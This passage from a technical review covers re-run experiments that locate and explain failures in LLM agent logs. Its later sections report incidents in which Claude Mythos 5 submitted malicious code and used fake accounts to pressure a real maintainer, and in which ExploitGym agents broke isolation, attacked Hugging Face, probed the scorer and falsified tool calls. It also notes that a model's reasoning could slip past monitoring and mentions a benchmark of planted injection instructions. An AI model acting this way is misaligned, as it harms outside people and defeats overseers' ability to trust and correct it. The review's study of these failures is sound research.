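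The comparisons for SymTrace are more informative. Intervening at a random step repaired 3.73% of failures, intervening at the last step repaired 1.31%, and restarting the whole task up to three times repaired 6.90%. Chance recovery is therefore unlikely to explain most of SymTrace's 20.15% repair rate. But the interventions at random and last steps did not include advice based on a symptom, so SymTrace's better result could come from the choice of step, the advice or both, as *Repair or Resample* acknowledges. Giving the same advice at a random step would help separate their effects.

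REFLECT includes both a wrong-step control and a placebo. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that REFLECT's repair runs use temperature 0 and its control runs use 0.2, so the two differ in randomness as well as in the correction. Canale and Soulis write that none of the earlier methods reports its scores relative to a placebo at the same step, so REFLECT probably uses its controls as a check without subtracting their scores from its own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also write that Causal Agent Replay, CausalFlow, DoVer and REFLECT do not report how closely their restored episodes matched the originals.

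### When the change does not take effect

A re-run can also fail for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. DoVer therefore uses a language model to check whether the agents followed the edited instruction. If they followed it in at least two of three runs but made little or no progress, the diagnosis counts as refuted. In one such case, the diagnosis was that a browsing agent had failed to find a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When instructed to open the file, the agent did so, and the task still failed.

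If the agents do not follow the instruction, the result is usually inconclusive. On the two sets of Who&When tasks, 67% and 58% of diagnoses were inconclusive, compared with 29% on the easier questions. One browsing agent was told to jump to the end of an article, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues later added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, and DoVer could then solve three failures that had been inconclusive. A missing ability had caused those failures, and changing a single instruction could not have revealed it.

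*EDGE* (2026), a method for failures with several errors (unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method of the same name), makes this check separately. One model judge decides whether the change removed the named error. A second judge compares what followed in the original and the re-run only if the error was removed. The first judge should require only that the misleading content is gone, not that the corrected input contains the right behaviour. A tester could apply the same check to the refund agent by confirming that it received the current policy in place of the outdated one.

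Even when a change takes effect, the agent may repeat its mistake later. If the refund agent reads the current policy but then copies the 20 euros from the ticket, the refund is still wrong. This counts against the claim that the outdated policy alone caused the error, but it does not show that opening that policy was harmless.

### Why a repair need not reveal the cause

The main objection to all these methods is that changing an action can rescue an episode without correcting what originally went wrong. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 or issue the right refund at step 40 would work, and either correction earns full credit in ReplayRCA. The decisive step is defined as the earliest one where a correction succeeds, so a tester who wants to find it has to try correcting the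 earlier steps too.

The problem is worse when the replacement gives the agent help it never had. If a tester replaced the refund agent's action 2, opening the order, with a note saying that 15 euros is due, the agent would probably pay 15 euros, even though opening the order was not a mistake. In the compensation episode, nine models wrote the customer email for the agent, and one put a total of 259.40 euros in the subject line. The success of these emails shows that a correct email was enough to complete the task, but not why the agent had failed to write one.

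In CausalFlow, the model that writes the corrections sees the correct answer to the task but is told not to use it directly. Withholding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on a set of difficult web-search questions, where the full method had repaired only 22% of failures. It lowered the rate by 6 points on medical browsing and raised it by 6.4 points on programming tasks. The web-search repairs may therefore have depended largely on the answer rather than on a correct diagnosis.

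A re-run can succeed without repairing the original fault. *Repair or Resample* describes a case in which agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. They never obtained the weather data, because it was missing from the text they extracted from the web pages. After a full restart they still lacked the data, but they answered 30% and said they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted the answer.

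Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting what a replacement may contain. ReplayRCA allows a single tool call, deletes free-text fields such as the reason for a refund, and shortens other text, so a diagnoser cannot send the agent a plan. The diagnoser can still supply a correct amount or write an email, but much of the effect evidently does not depend on giving the agent a finished result. Replacements that only made the agent read something it had skipped had an average effect of 41.1 points, compared with 46.5 points for replacements that redid the faulty action directly. However, the two groups cover different failures, and telling an agent where to look also helps it.

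CausalFlow gives priority to the correction that changes the fewest words. This is a weaker safeguard, because even a tiny edit can contain the entire answer, as changing "20" to "15" in the refund agent's calculation does. It is better to test an explanation using only actions that were open to the agent at the time. Opening the current policy at action 4 meets this rule if the document was among the search results from action 3.

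Wrong-step controls address the same problem by giving the same help at a different step. Suppose a tester inserts the message "Check that the policy is current" just before action 4, and the agent succeeds in four of five continuations. If the message works equally well before action 1, its success is weak evidence about action 4 in particular. Some control steps should come earlier in the episode than the step being tested, since a later message would fail simply because the agent had already paid.

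Canale and Soulis also answer the objection by limiting their claim. They say their score measures whether an intervention works, not whether it identifies the root cause, and that studying why agents fail also requires labels. That may be enough for an operator who wants to prevent the next wrong refund. For the refund agent, the comparable claim is that when the episode is re-run from just before action 4, opening the current policy instead of the outdated one raises the rate of correct refunds by 60 percentage points. This directly supports the explanation that the outdated policy caused the wrong refund, because the replacement changes only which policy the agent opens.

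ReplayRCA's score doesn't check whether the replacement action follows from the explanation. Each model also wrote a short diagnosis, but the score depends only on the step and the action, so a model could give a false explanation, propose a good action and receive full credit. A tester who wants to check the explanation should derive the replacement from its wording and settle on it before running anything.

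## How many re-runs are needed, and failures with several causes

The refund agent paid the right amount in four of five continuations after opening the current policy, but in only one of five placebo re-runs. A difference of 60 percentage points looks convincing, yet with so few runs it could easily arise by chance. Fisher's exact test puts a number on this. Five of the ten runs succeeded. If the choice of policy made no difference, those five successes could have fallen on any five of the ten runs with equal probability, which gives 252 possible patterns. In 26 of them, at least four successes fall among the runs with the current policy, and in another 26, at least four fall among the placebos. The probability of a difference at least this large in either direction, called the two-sided p-value, is therefore

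$$p = \frac{26 + 26}{252} \approx 0.21$$

Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. With five re-runs in each arm of the comparison, only success counts of 5 to 0, 5 to 1 or 4 to 0 meet that threshold. Even if the current policy raised the success rate from 20% to 80%, a test of this size would produce a p-value below 0.05 only 38% of the time.

With 16 re-runs per arm, almost the same rates would give 13 successes against 3 and lower the p-value to about 0.001. The 95% interval for the effect would narrow from roughly 0–83 points to 28–80 points. A test of this size would detect a true difference of 60 points more than 90% of the time. Smaller effects need far more re-runs. A tester needs about 80 per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%.

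Five re-runs per arm can be enough for an average over many failures, which is how Canale and Soulis used them, but they are rarely enough for a single failure. For example, the 60-point gap at step 42 of the compensation episode has a p-value of 0.17.

### Steps, alternatives and repeats

Searching for a cause costs much more than testing one that an explanation has already named. The number of continuations is the number of steps, times the number of actions tried at each step (including the original), times the number of repeats. For a log of 50 steps, with four alternatives per step and 16 repeats, that is

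$$50 \times (4 + 1) \times 16 = 4{,}000$$

At the continuation length and token price used for ReplayRCA, this costs about 625 dollars.

A search also produces more false alarms. If none of the 50 steps matters, testing each at the 0.05 level could flag two or three anyway. Choosing the best of several alternative actions produces more. Suppose four alternatives all succeed 20% of the time, exactly like the original action. With five re-runs each, there is a 70% chance that at least one succeeds twice or more and appears to double the success rate. A tester who picks an action this way should measure its effect again with fresh re-runs.

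Searching in stages reduces the number of re-runs needed. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks. Without replacing any actions, they restarted the agent from successive points in a failed episode and measured how often it succeeded from each. A fall in the success rate between two points shows where the agent went wrong. They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that. They then repeatedly halved the intervals with the largest falls to narrow down their locations, and ran up to 32 continuations on either side of the largest fall.

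In one episode, the success rate fell from 9 of 32 to 0 of 32 (p ≈ 0.002) at step 6, when the agent ran a file search and turned to the wrong part of the program. Most episodes were less clear. The procedure took an average of 331 continuations per episode, 55 of them to check steps that model judges had named. To test its precision, Shen and colleagues simulated the procedure repeatedly, treating the measured success rates as the true ones. Without the judge checks, it found the right step in 28% of simulations and came within three steps of it in 47%.

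### Measuring the same effects twice

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, tested whether re-runs give repeatable results. The agent, a language model with 7 billion parameters, carried out household tasks in a simulated environment called ALFWorld. Zhang chose four steps in each of 43 recorded episodes, 172 steps in total, and tried the original action and four alternatives at each. Zhang ran two independent sets of 16 continuations for each action, or 27,520 continuations altogether. Because the model was small, this took only about 28 hours on one data-centre GPU.

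The effect of a step was the success rate with the original action minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. Zhang compared the two sets using two kinds of correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the effects in one set follow a straight line when plotted against those in the other. Spearman's correlation replaces the effects with their ranks and so measures whether both sets put the steps in the same order. An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

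| Step | Effect in set A, points | Effect in set B, points | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Pearson's correlation is 0.98 because the same step has the one large effect in both sets, but Spearman's is exactly 0 because the other four steps are in reverse order.

Zhang's results differed in the same direction. With 16 continuations per action in both sets, Pearson's correlation was 0.736 and Spearman's was 0.330. When Zhang used only one continuation per action from the first set, both were 0.236. More re-runs therefore improved the estimates of effect size much more than the ranking of steps, probably because many steps had little or no effect and small errors could reorder them.

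The ranking was more reliable within episodes. Zhang compared 258 pairs of steps from the same episode. In 108 pairs, the two steps had equal effects in at least one set. In 103 of the other 150 pairs (69%), the same step had the larger effect in both sets, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even with 80 continuations per step, only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set were distinguishable from zero. Zhang's intervals were cautious because each had to allow for error in five success rates, and half the intervals were more than 59 points wide. So many of the other 169 steps may have had some effect. But a developer who ranked the steps by importance using one set would have got a rather different ranking from the other.

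### Crediting the action or the step

Zhang also used the re-runs to test methods of choosing where to intervene in 30 failed episodes. One method picked the step, out of the four in each episode, where the model had given its own action the lowest probability. Zhang used the first set of re-runs to choose an alternative action for that step and the second set to measure how well it worked. The alternative succeeded in 10.2% of continuations and the original action in 1.7%, a gain of 8.54 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 20.6).

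This gain shows that the replacement was better than the original action, but not that the method had found a particularly good step, because a better action might have helped just as much at another step. To check this, Zhang also picked steps at random and chose the replacements by the same rule. With these replacements, 6.9% of continuations succeeded, only 3.33 percentage points less than with the method's steps, and the interval for the difference (−2.1 to 13.3) includes zero. The method's choice of step may have some value, but 30 episodes were too few to tell.

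The success rates of the replacements are a fairer comparison than their gains over the original actions. The gain at the chosen steps was 8.54 points, almost three times the 3.1 points at the random steps, but part of that difference arises because the original actions succeeded less often at the chosen steps (1.7% of the time, compared with 3.75% at the random ones).

### When two errors combine

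Logs often contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 logs in TRAIL, a collection annotated for errors, have more than one, with an average of four per log. When a log has several errors, correcting them one at a time can give misleading results, as two versions of the refund case show.

In the wrong-order version, the agent opens another customer's order at action 2 and the outdated policy at action 4, then pays 20 euros to the wrong person. Correcting only action 2 still gives the right customer the wrong amount, and correcting only action 4 still sends 15 euros to the wrong customer. Either error is enough to make the run fail, so a tester who corrects only one error per re-run would wrongly conclude that neither caused the failure.

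In the skipped-check version, the agent opens the right order but still opens the outdated policy at action 4. At action 5, it calculates the amount without checking the policy's date, which would have led it to the current version. The failure occurs only when the agent makes both errors, so correcting either one prevents it.

The usual definition of the decisive step works poorly for both versions. In the wrong-order version, no single correction succeeds, so there is no decisive step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) explicitly defines the step only for episodes that a single correction would rescue. In the skipped-check version, either correction succeeds on its own, but the definition selects only the earlier one, which leaves out action 5.

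The Shapley value, introduced in game theory in 1953, divides a joint result among the players who contributed to it. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) describes its use for teams of language-model agents, with each agent as a player. The players can also be errors. Let $v(S) = 1$ if the episode fails when all errors except those in the set $S$ are corrected, and $v(S) = 0$ if it succeeds. If we start with no errors and put them back one at a time, each may change $v$. An error's Shapley value $\phi$ is the average change it makes over all possible orders.

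Two errors can return in only two orders, so the value of error 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr) + \bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the wrong-order version, each error causes failure by itself:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the skipped-check version, only the two together do:

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0 - 0) + (1 - 0)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

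Error 2 also gets one half in both versions, by symmetry. This is a fair division of blame, but it hides what a developer most needs to know. The developer has to fix both errors in the wrong-order version, while either fix is enough in the skipped-check version. The interaction between the errors reveals the difference:

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction between the two errors is −1 when either error alone is enough to cause the failure and +1 when the failure needs both. Calculating it takes no extra re-runs, because the Shapley values already require all four results (with neither error, with each error alone, and with both). Researchers who publish Shapley values should therefore publish those four results too.

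Shah estimated Shapley values in an artificial model that has three steps and fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Those two steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and the third received about 0. The values add up to roughly 0.91 instead of 1 because Shah lets the agent choose again at a step instead of correcting it, and both steps go wrong again 9% of the time.

The number of re-runs doubles with each suspected error. Two errors have four combinations, or 64 re-runs at 16 each. Ten have 1,024 combinations, or 16,384 re-runs, so Shah samples random orders of the errors instead of trying every combination. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also divides responsibility by Shapley values but, according to Shah, infers the causal links from finished logs, which avoids the re-runs but leaves the links untested. *Tracing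 Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) predicts a set of error steps instead of a single step, on the grounds that single corrections cannot capture errors that jointly cause a failure.

### Actual causation

Philosophers have long discussed cases in which an event would have happened even without its cause. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's influential 2005 treatment covers actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event rather than what tends to cause events of that kind. Like David Lewis, they define causes by what would have happened otherwise, but they allow certain other facts to stay fixed during the comparison.

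This helps when an agent has a second route to the same mistake. Suppose the refund agent took its 20 euros from the outdated policy but would have copied 20 euros from the customer's ticket if it had opened the current policy. Replacing action 4 would not change the payment, so a simple re-run would miss the outdated policy's role. Halpern and Pearl's approach holds fixed the fact that the agent did not use the figure in the ticket. A tester can do the same by supplying the current policy and also removing the amount from the ticket. If the agent now pays 15 euros, and still pays 20 when only the ticket has changed, the outdated policy was a cause of the original payment, even though correcting the policy alone would not have prevented the mistake.

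Hana Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, equal to $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the result depends on a given error. In the wrong-order version, the tester has to correct one error before the other makes a difference, so $k = 1$ and each error has a responsibility of 1/2. In the skipped-check version, the result already depends on each error, so $k = 0$ and each has a responsibility of 1. Unlike the Shapley value, this measure distinguishes the two versions.

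Actual causation is less useful for choosing what to fix, because it can identify many causes. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies it to simulated agents that act together over time, and most of the episodes had at least 13 actual causes.

### Rival definitions of the decisive step

Even when a single correction can turn a failed episode into a success, researchers disagree about which step to call "decisive". Suppose a very large number of re-runs gave the success rates below, and the agent's chance of success just before action 3 was 70%.

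| Original action | Success after the original action | Success after the best replacement | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: searches with a vague term | 60% | 75% | +15 |
| 4: opens the outdated policy | 20% | 80% | +60 |
| 5: calculates 20 euros | 10% | 95% | +85 |
| 6: pays 20 euros | 0% | 70% | +70 |

Paying 15 euros at action 6 works less well than correcting the calculation because the agent sometimes notices that the payment doesn't match its calculation and sends another 5 euros. Four definitions now pick four different actions:

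- The earliest correctable step is action 3, since a better search can lead to success. Zhang and colleagues use this definition for Who&When, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, adopt it.
- The largest fall in the chance of success, which Shen and colleagues look for, comes at action 4, from 60% to 20%.
- The most effective repair, which earns the highest score in ReplayRCA, is at action 5.
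- The earliest step after which failure is inevitable is action 6. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses this definition for its benchmark, TraceElephant.

Which step a tester names as the earliest correctable one also depends on the number of re-runs. Detecting the 15-point effect at action 3 would take about 150 re-runs per arm. A tester who did 16 would probably miss it and name action 4 instead.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes a case where its rule for assigning blame gives a different result from Who&When's. One agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent fails to notice. Under the TraceElephant rule, the checker is at fault, because the system could still have recovered until then. Under the Who&When rule, the agent that invented the fact is at fault if correcting its error would have rescued the episode. Because the two benchmarks define fault somewhat differently,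 a judge's scores on them are not directly comparable.

Some papers mix the definitions. *CORRECT* (2025) first describes decisive errors as those that make success impossible, then formally defines the decisive error as the earliest correctable one. In the table, action 6 fits the first definition and action 3 fits the second.

It is also hard to show by experiment that a failure was inevitable, because no number of failed re-runs proves that success was impossible. Shen and colleagues instead look for the point after which the chance of success stays below 15%. They require 24 continuations without a success, which an agent with a 15% chance of success would produce only about 2% of the time. This point is useful for deciding when to abandon an attempt. They calculate that restarting failed runs at this point would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 53%.

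Low agreement between a judge and a re-run may be due as much to the definition of a mistake as to the judge. Shen and colleagues asked four models for the first mistake in each failed episode, and only 7 of the models' 188 answers named the step with the largest fall. But the first mistake need not cause the largest fall, and the re-runs locate that step imprecisely. Testing the steps the models named is more informative, and Shen and colleagues measured no fall at 64 of the 95 distinct steps they tested.

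A tester checking a particular explanation can avoid much of this dispute. If the explanation is "The refund was wrong because the agent opened an outdated policy", the tester already knows which step to change and how. The tester only has to measure the effect of that change, whether or not some definition would call the step decisive.

### Failures without a decisive step

Shen and colleagues found that one step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success in only 17 of their 47 failed episodes. In the other 30, the chance declined more gradually. A weaker agent showed the same pattern, with 20 sudden failures and 40 gradual ones. These measurements seem to contradict the claim in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) that a long episode typically goes wrong at a single step and that all later steps inherit the damage.

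These shares may not apply to agents in general, because Shen and colleagues studied only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts. Each continuation was also limited to the number of steps left in the original run, and 31% of continuations ran out, which explains part of the decline. Still, when the decline is gradual, someone looking for a single decisive step may get an answer that another set of re-runs would not confirm.

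If the agent had almost no chance of success from the beginning, no step can have lowered that chance much. In 28 of the 150 tasks that Shen and colleagues started with, the agent failed all eight attempts. An explanation that attributes such a failure to step 12 is probably wrong, since the agent may lack an ability or a tool that the task requires.

Failures by omission, such as handing the customer over to a colleague without paying the refund, are another exception, because no step makes the failure inevitable. The hand-off may still be the earliest correctable mistake, if the agent would have paid the refund after searching the policies instead. But if the agent never checked a policy's date, it could have done so at several points, and choosing one of them is arbitrary. Benchmarks should therefore accept "no decisive step" as an answer.

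A tester can still check whether the hand-off caused the failure, but needs a different placebo. Repeating the hand-off ends the episode immediately, so that placebo always fails, and any replacement that works looks entirely responsible for the success. The tester learns more by letting the agent choose again at that point. If the agent completes the refund in 12 of 16 such re-runs, the original hand-off was an unlucky choice. If it hands the customer over every time, the hand-off is a stable habit that the tester still has to explain.

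## Testing claims about why the agent chose to act

Re-running the refund agent with the current policy shows the effect of opening the outdated one, but not why the agent opened it. To test a claimed reason, a tester changes only that reason and counts how often the agent still makes the same choice.

To test the explanation "The agent opened that policy because it came first in the search results," the tester restores the episode to just before action 4 and reverses the order of the results from action 3, without altering any title or document. The agent then picks a document. For comparison, the tester re-runs the episode with the results in their original order and lets the agent pick. The usual placebo re-run would not work here because it forces the original action, and the tester wants to know how often the agent takes that action by itself.

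Each re-run can stop as soon as the agent has opened a document. If that takes one model call of 12,400 input tokens, the average in the ReplayRCA experiments, 32 re-runs cost about 80 cents at the price assumed earlier.

Suppose the search returned five documents with the outdated policy at the top, and the tester does 16 re-runs with each order. These are some possible results:

| Opens the outdated policy, original order | Opens it, reversed order | Interpretation |
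|---|---|---|
| 14 of 16 | 3 of 16 | Position was a major reason (p ≈ 0.0002) |
| 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 | Position may have contributed, but the evidence is borderline (p ≈ 0.05) |
| 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | Position was not the main reason |
| 5 of 16 | 4 of 16 | The agent seldom makes this choice, so the original may have been chance |

The agent chose the same option in 14 of the 16 re-runs for each order, which refutes the claim that position was the main reason for its choice. However, a test this small could easily miss an effect of 20 percentage points.

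The document the agent opens instead also matters. If the agent takes the top result, it should now open whatever has moved to the top, even a document about delivery times. If it opens the current policy from second place, it may be reading down the list until something looks relevant. Position still matters in that case, but the explanation needs rewording.

Each rival reason requires separate re-runs. To test whether the title attracted the agent, the tester can swap the titles of the two policies and keep the order the same. Order and title may both matter, so the safest design covers all four combinations of the two, which takes 64 re-runs.

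### Changing the agent's history

Other explanations refer to something earlier in the episode, such as a mistake, the source of a statement or the sheer length of the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four changes to the history that can test them while the state of the environment stays fixed. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Change to the history | In the refund case | Explanation it tests |
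|---|---|---|
| Repair an error | Correct the calculation before the agent pays | It paid 20 euros because its own calculation gave that figure |
| Reassign who said something | Attribute the agent's note "20 euros is due" to the customer | It didn't check the figure because the figure was its own |
| Substitute neutral filler of equal length | Replace earlier entries with harmless text | It stopped checking because the history had become long |
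| Insert an error | Add a wrong amount to an episode that went well | A wrong figure in the history is enough to make it overpay |

Attributing a statement to a different source can greatly change how a model responds to it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which researchers took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The experiments used maths and logic problems, so the size of the effect may differ for agents with tools.

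*The Memory Curse* (2026) tested filler of equal length on models playing repeated games where each player gains by exploiting the other. Researchers replaced past rounds with the same number of invented ones in which the players cooperated. One model's rate of cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and weaker models' rates rose less. The history was as long as before, so its length alone cannot explain the original lack of cooperation. But the replacement both removed bad experiences and supplied good examples, and only neutral filler would separate the two effects.

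The evidence on repairing errors is less direct. In one experiment with chat models, researchers repaired the question, the stored memory or both, then let the conversation continue. The nearest measured effect comes from *ChainSWE* (2026), where coding agents fix several bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the program to a correct state, and 36.5% when the agents inherited a program with earlier work in it. Resetting the program changes the files but not what the agent remembers.

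Researchers produced the failures in Who&When Pro by inserting errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026) measures the effect of errors more finely, by constructing histories with a chosen error rate and then testing the model on turn 100. This shows how the model's performance depends on the mistakes it appears to have made earlier.

When a tester changes the agent's history, the new version still has to match the environment. If the refund agent has already paid, for example, a tester who changes the payment in the history also has to change the payment records.

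### A pattern created by the benchmark

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also report that a finished set of logs nearly led them to conclude, falsely, that agents obey instructions from online services because they trust services more than files. The logs came from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 episodes in which someone has planted harmful instructions for agents to find. Some instructions arrive in a service's response and others in places such as local files. The false explanation seemed natural because 84.9% of the 9,199 episodes in which the attack worked involved a service response.

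But the benchmark's designers had put the instruction in a service response in 225 of the 266 task pairs that the researchers could classify (84.6%). Service responses would therefore account for about 85% of successful attacks even if agents treated every source alike. Adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it targeted, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. A ratio of 1 means that attacks work equally well through both kinds of source, so the data are compatible with agents trusting services more than other sources, less, or equally.

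The researchers could identify the moment when the agent first encountered the instruction in 97% of cases for service responses but only 69% for the other sources, so dividing successes by attempts for each source would not have produced comparable success rates. A better test would deliver the same instruction by both routes from the same restored state.

### What Mythos 5 took its target to be

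The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a real incident by changing the history. It tests models under permissive conditions, which included open internet access with some safety filters disabled, according to its *Incident Report*. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it.

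Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so one explanation for its attack is that it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the experiments that test this explanation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes them in detail.

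When an episode exceeds a model's input limit, the harness replaces the history with a summary from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed words such as "persona" and "sim", then added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Starting from each version, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. Separately, they let it continue the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the tool responses so that nothing reached the internet. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification.

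If the belief was the reason for the attack, attacks should have become rarer as the evidence against the belief grew. With about four or more clarifications about the maintainer, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it carried on attacking, or preparing to attack, in all 25 continuations. When the researchers also added a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in only 3 of 25. Mythos 5 had evidently taken in the summary, since the prohibition changed its behaviour.

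These counts refute the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because the information it had suggested the maintainer was simulated. They don't rule out that it came to believe this again during the task. In the continuations with 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. It answered "simulated" more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support this.

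Järviniemi and colleagues therefore suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common, with a frequency of 90%, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers keep such files. Another was that the exercise had to be solvable, so the attack must be the intended solution. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain them.

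The researchers also point out that every invalid argument they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of a motive than it seems, because the maintainer was real. Good arguments were available for the true conclusion, so invalid ones would tend to favour the false one even if the agent had no motive. A more informative test would keep the evidence about the maintainer the same and vary how much the agent needs the attack, for example by giving it a legitimate way to reach the data. If the invalid arguments then became rarer, the agent was probably making them because they were useful for the task.

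Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real. A tester who uses questions to measure an agent's beliefs should therefore try several wordings.

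Anthropic published its separate assessment on the same day as AISI's. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. A month earlier, in an assessment of other security incidents, Anthropic had also found biased reasoning in Mythos 5. It looked for the source of this bias in the model's training but could not identify a single root cause.

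### Why agents attacked Hugging Face

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated motives in a much larger incident but could not re-run anything. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag" as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

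METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This conclusion is based on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that they exchanged.

The agents' behaviour also supports the conclusion. Within hours of setting up their message board, they worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, so they hardly needed stolen answers. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many were also confident that their task was impossible, as an estimated 30 to 40% of the benchmark's tasks are. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell when the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, but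 many of their runs ended at about the same time, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on the check they feared, and a flag produced by their shortcut would have passed. An explanation of their efforts has to include what they believed, because the real scoring rules alone would make those efforts look pointless.

The reason so many joined is less certain. METR reports that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. An agent might have joined because it valued the group's project, or because it treated a message from another agent as an instruction. Repeating the runs with the same request attributed to different senders could help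 to separate these explanations.

The investigators could not do such re-runs because OpenAI had deactivated the internal research model used by about 95% of the agents after the incident. With that model, they could have restarted agents and told them that the scorer compared only the flag. If the original agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, few of the restarted agents should have done so.

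The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in model use. They could check only part of this analysis. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it misled the investigators.

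### Written reasoning as evidence

Both investigations relied heavily on the reasoning that models write before they act. Järviniemi and colleagues consider it crucial to understanding the AISI incident, though they acknowledge that they cannot verify it. The reasoning is mainly useful for suggesting explanations. Without it, few people would have guessed that the agents attacking Hugging Face were worried about a check that didn't exist.

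A model's reasoning is more credible when the model isn't writing it for an audience. The ExploitGym agents worked hard to make their recorded actions look legitimate, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool calls, mostly as small experiments. But the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and some wrote openly about wanting to fool the scorer, so in this incident the reasoning may have been more reliable than parts of the action log.

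A model's statements about itself can still depend on the wording in its context rather than on the facts. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models a task in which every submission was rejected and had them rate their own discomfort from 1 to 7 with each tool call. One tool was described as resetting the model's "processing state" and relieving strain, but it had no effect on the task. After using it, the models rated their discomfort 1.17 points lower on average, though none of the experiment's 200 runs succeeded. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect. The description alone was enough to produce the drop, and two of the four models still showed it when told to ignore such language.

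Szeider does not settle whether the ratings were false or accurately described an internal state that the wording had changed. The ratings were also given on request, not as reasons for a choice. Even so, the refund agent might write "I was confident that this policy applied" because the document was titled "Official refund policy", without any evidence of the document's date.

An agent's stated reasons can also hide a problem from a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Such reasoning could also mislead a person or model judge who reads the log for motives.

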